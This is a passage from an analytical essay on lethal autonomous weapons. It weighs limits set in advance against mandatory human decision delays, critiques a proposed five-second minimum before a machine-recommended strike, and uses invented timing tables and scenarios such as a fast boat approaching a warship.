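The night-time limit in Wood's example works only while farmers stay at home after dark. If fighting reaches their village, families may load their tractors and flee at night through the same valley. The commander's information was correct when they set the limit, but the attack itself may have made it wrong. Because nobody can recall the weapon, the families are protected only if the commander anticipated their flight. A shorter active period would reduce this risk by leaving less time for the situation to change.

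One mistake in the limits can also affect every system that uses them. If 100 operators each have an independent 5% chance of choosing the wrong target, five of them make a mistake on average. If 100 weapons share one rule that has a 5% chance of being wrong for the area, the average is still five mistakes, but usually there are none and occasionally there are 100 at once. Shared errors are easier to correct after somebody finds them, because engineers can change the rule everywhere, but this doesn't help if all 100 weapons are already in the air.

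One fault affected about three million glucose sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. Abbott found the fault through internal testing, and a patient can detect it in an individual sensor with a finger-prick meter. Wood's weapon offers no similar chance to catch a fault after launch.

Advance limits also spread responsibility across many people. A commander whose weapon hits a school bus may have relied on the procurement office, which relied on the manufacturer's tests. Santoro answers that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and could do the same for engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed established procedures.

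His answer works if investigators can identify somebody who was negligent. It is less satisfying when everyone acted reasonably on incomplete information but their combined decisions were deadly. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other if nobody had divided their duties. An army could reduce this risk by naming one officer to approve each limit, recording the evidence for it and setting an expiry date. When the limit expired, someone would have to check whether the farmers still stay home at night.

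### A five-second minimum

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a law requiring a minimum delay of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The delay would apply to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when the decision is not time-critical.

The required delay would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells or missiles, because some of these have only milliseconds to react. Commanders could also waive the delay for operational reasons, or lengthen it where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. These exceptions avoid most of Wood's objection that a demand for human control would ban missile defence.

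The group bases its figure of five seconds mainly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. It says people gain almost no useful awareness of a situation in less than about three seconds, their understanding keeps improving until about seven, and further time helps less. Five seconds is midway between the two. For an upper limit, the group cites research in which people identified targets less well when the positions they received were about ten seconds out of date.

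The driver studies described earlier support only the claim that less than three seconds is usually too short. Some drivers needed up to 20 seconds to regain awareness, and even with six seconds, drivers left many possible hazards unchecked. Drivers can also see the road directly, while an officer may see only a software-generated score and symbol.

The evidence for the upper limit is even weaker, because it concerns outdated information. If the display keeps updating during a pause, a person can wait longer than ten seconds without relying on the target's old position. The target may escape during the wait, but how much that matters depends on the target.

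The time condition from the first section gives a more direct test, with a decision window of five seconds. The times below are invented:

| What the officer does | Notice | Judge | Act, and system responds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the launch when a colleague shouts "friendly" | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| Reads on the display that an aircraft is climbing | 1 s | 2 s | 1 s | 4 s |
| Asks a neighbouring unit what it sees | 1 s | 20 s | 1 s | 22 s |
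| Finds and studies a recent photograph of a building | 1 s | 10 min | 1 s | about 10 min |

Five seconds is enough to stop an attack for a reason that is already obvious, but not to find out who or what the target is. In the group's own example, a naval officer's screen shows a hostile boat with 94% confidence. She has no time to ask whether the radio signal that the software detected came from the boat in the satellite image. With five seconds, she could ask, but she would probably not get an answer.

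She may have time for a much longer delay. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds and 1.2 kilometres in a minute. If it is ten kilometres away, she can spend a minute checking and it will still be more than eight kilometres away. This points to a general problem with the proposal, which exempts the most urgent decisions and sets a wait of five seconds that is unnecessarily short for many of the others.

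The group also cites the Tornado shooting, in which it says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and the impact. The RAF inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute, which is 12 times the proposed five-second minimum. The group concedes that five seconds might not have prevented the deaths. The rule might not have applied anyway, because the software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, which is an exception. In Gaza, the reported 20-second checks were four times as long as the minimum, but they could not catch most of the reported errors.

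Still, a fixed minimum delay between recommendation and launch is easier to check than the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate" human judgement in Directive 3000.09. An inspector can compare the two recorded times and quickly find any attack that broke the rule. The delay would also prevent software from turning a recommendation into an attack instantly, giving people at least some chance to stop it.

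The proposal does not specify whether an attack needs the officer's approval or proceeds unless the officer vetoes it, and the rule would have to state this to be useful. With only a veto, an officer who spends the five seconds trying to understand the screen has in effect allowed the attack. Commanders might also treat the legal minimum as the normal time for a decision, which the group does not intend.

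### Choosing between limits and delays

A delay is useful if a person can learn something during it that would change the decision, and if waiting does less harm than a mistake. Advance limits are useful if people can describe the acceptable actions accurately beforehand. The right choice therefore depends on more than the length of the window:

| Situation | Better answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
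| A mortar shell is about to land on a base | Limits set in advance | Nobody has time to approve, and few harmless objects look like a shell |
| A pump adjusts background insulin overnight | Limits set in advance, with alarms | Each dose is small and a new reading follows |
| An army lists a house as a target | A delay until somebody finishes the check | The check takes minutes or hours, and the house will still be there |
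| A fast boat approaches a warship from far away | A delay, with radio warnings | The boat's response gives the crew new information |
| An unidentified aircraft approaches an air defence battery | Neither is enough alone | The aircraft may be friendly, and waiting may be fatal |

For the house, the law could specify the evidence required instead of the number of seconds. For example, an officer might have to see a photograph taken within the past week before anyone could approve the strike. The five seconds would then be irrelevant, because the strike could not go ahead until someone had obtained the photograph, even if that took two days. Commanders would have less reason to dislike this delay than they would with a target that is likely to move.

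The battery needs both limits set in advance and forced delays. Commanders can decide beforehand where the system may fire automatically and where it must wait. They might allow automatic fire only during a confirmed missile attack and outside the corridors that friendly and civilian aircraft use. Inside a corridor, the system would hold fire until an officer approved. This would reduce the risk to airliners, but it would also give an enemy a reason to send missiles through the corridor. The crew would therefore still need working radios and a reliable way to identify aircraft.
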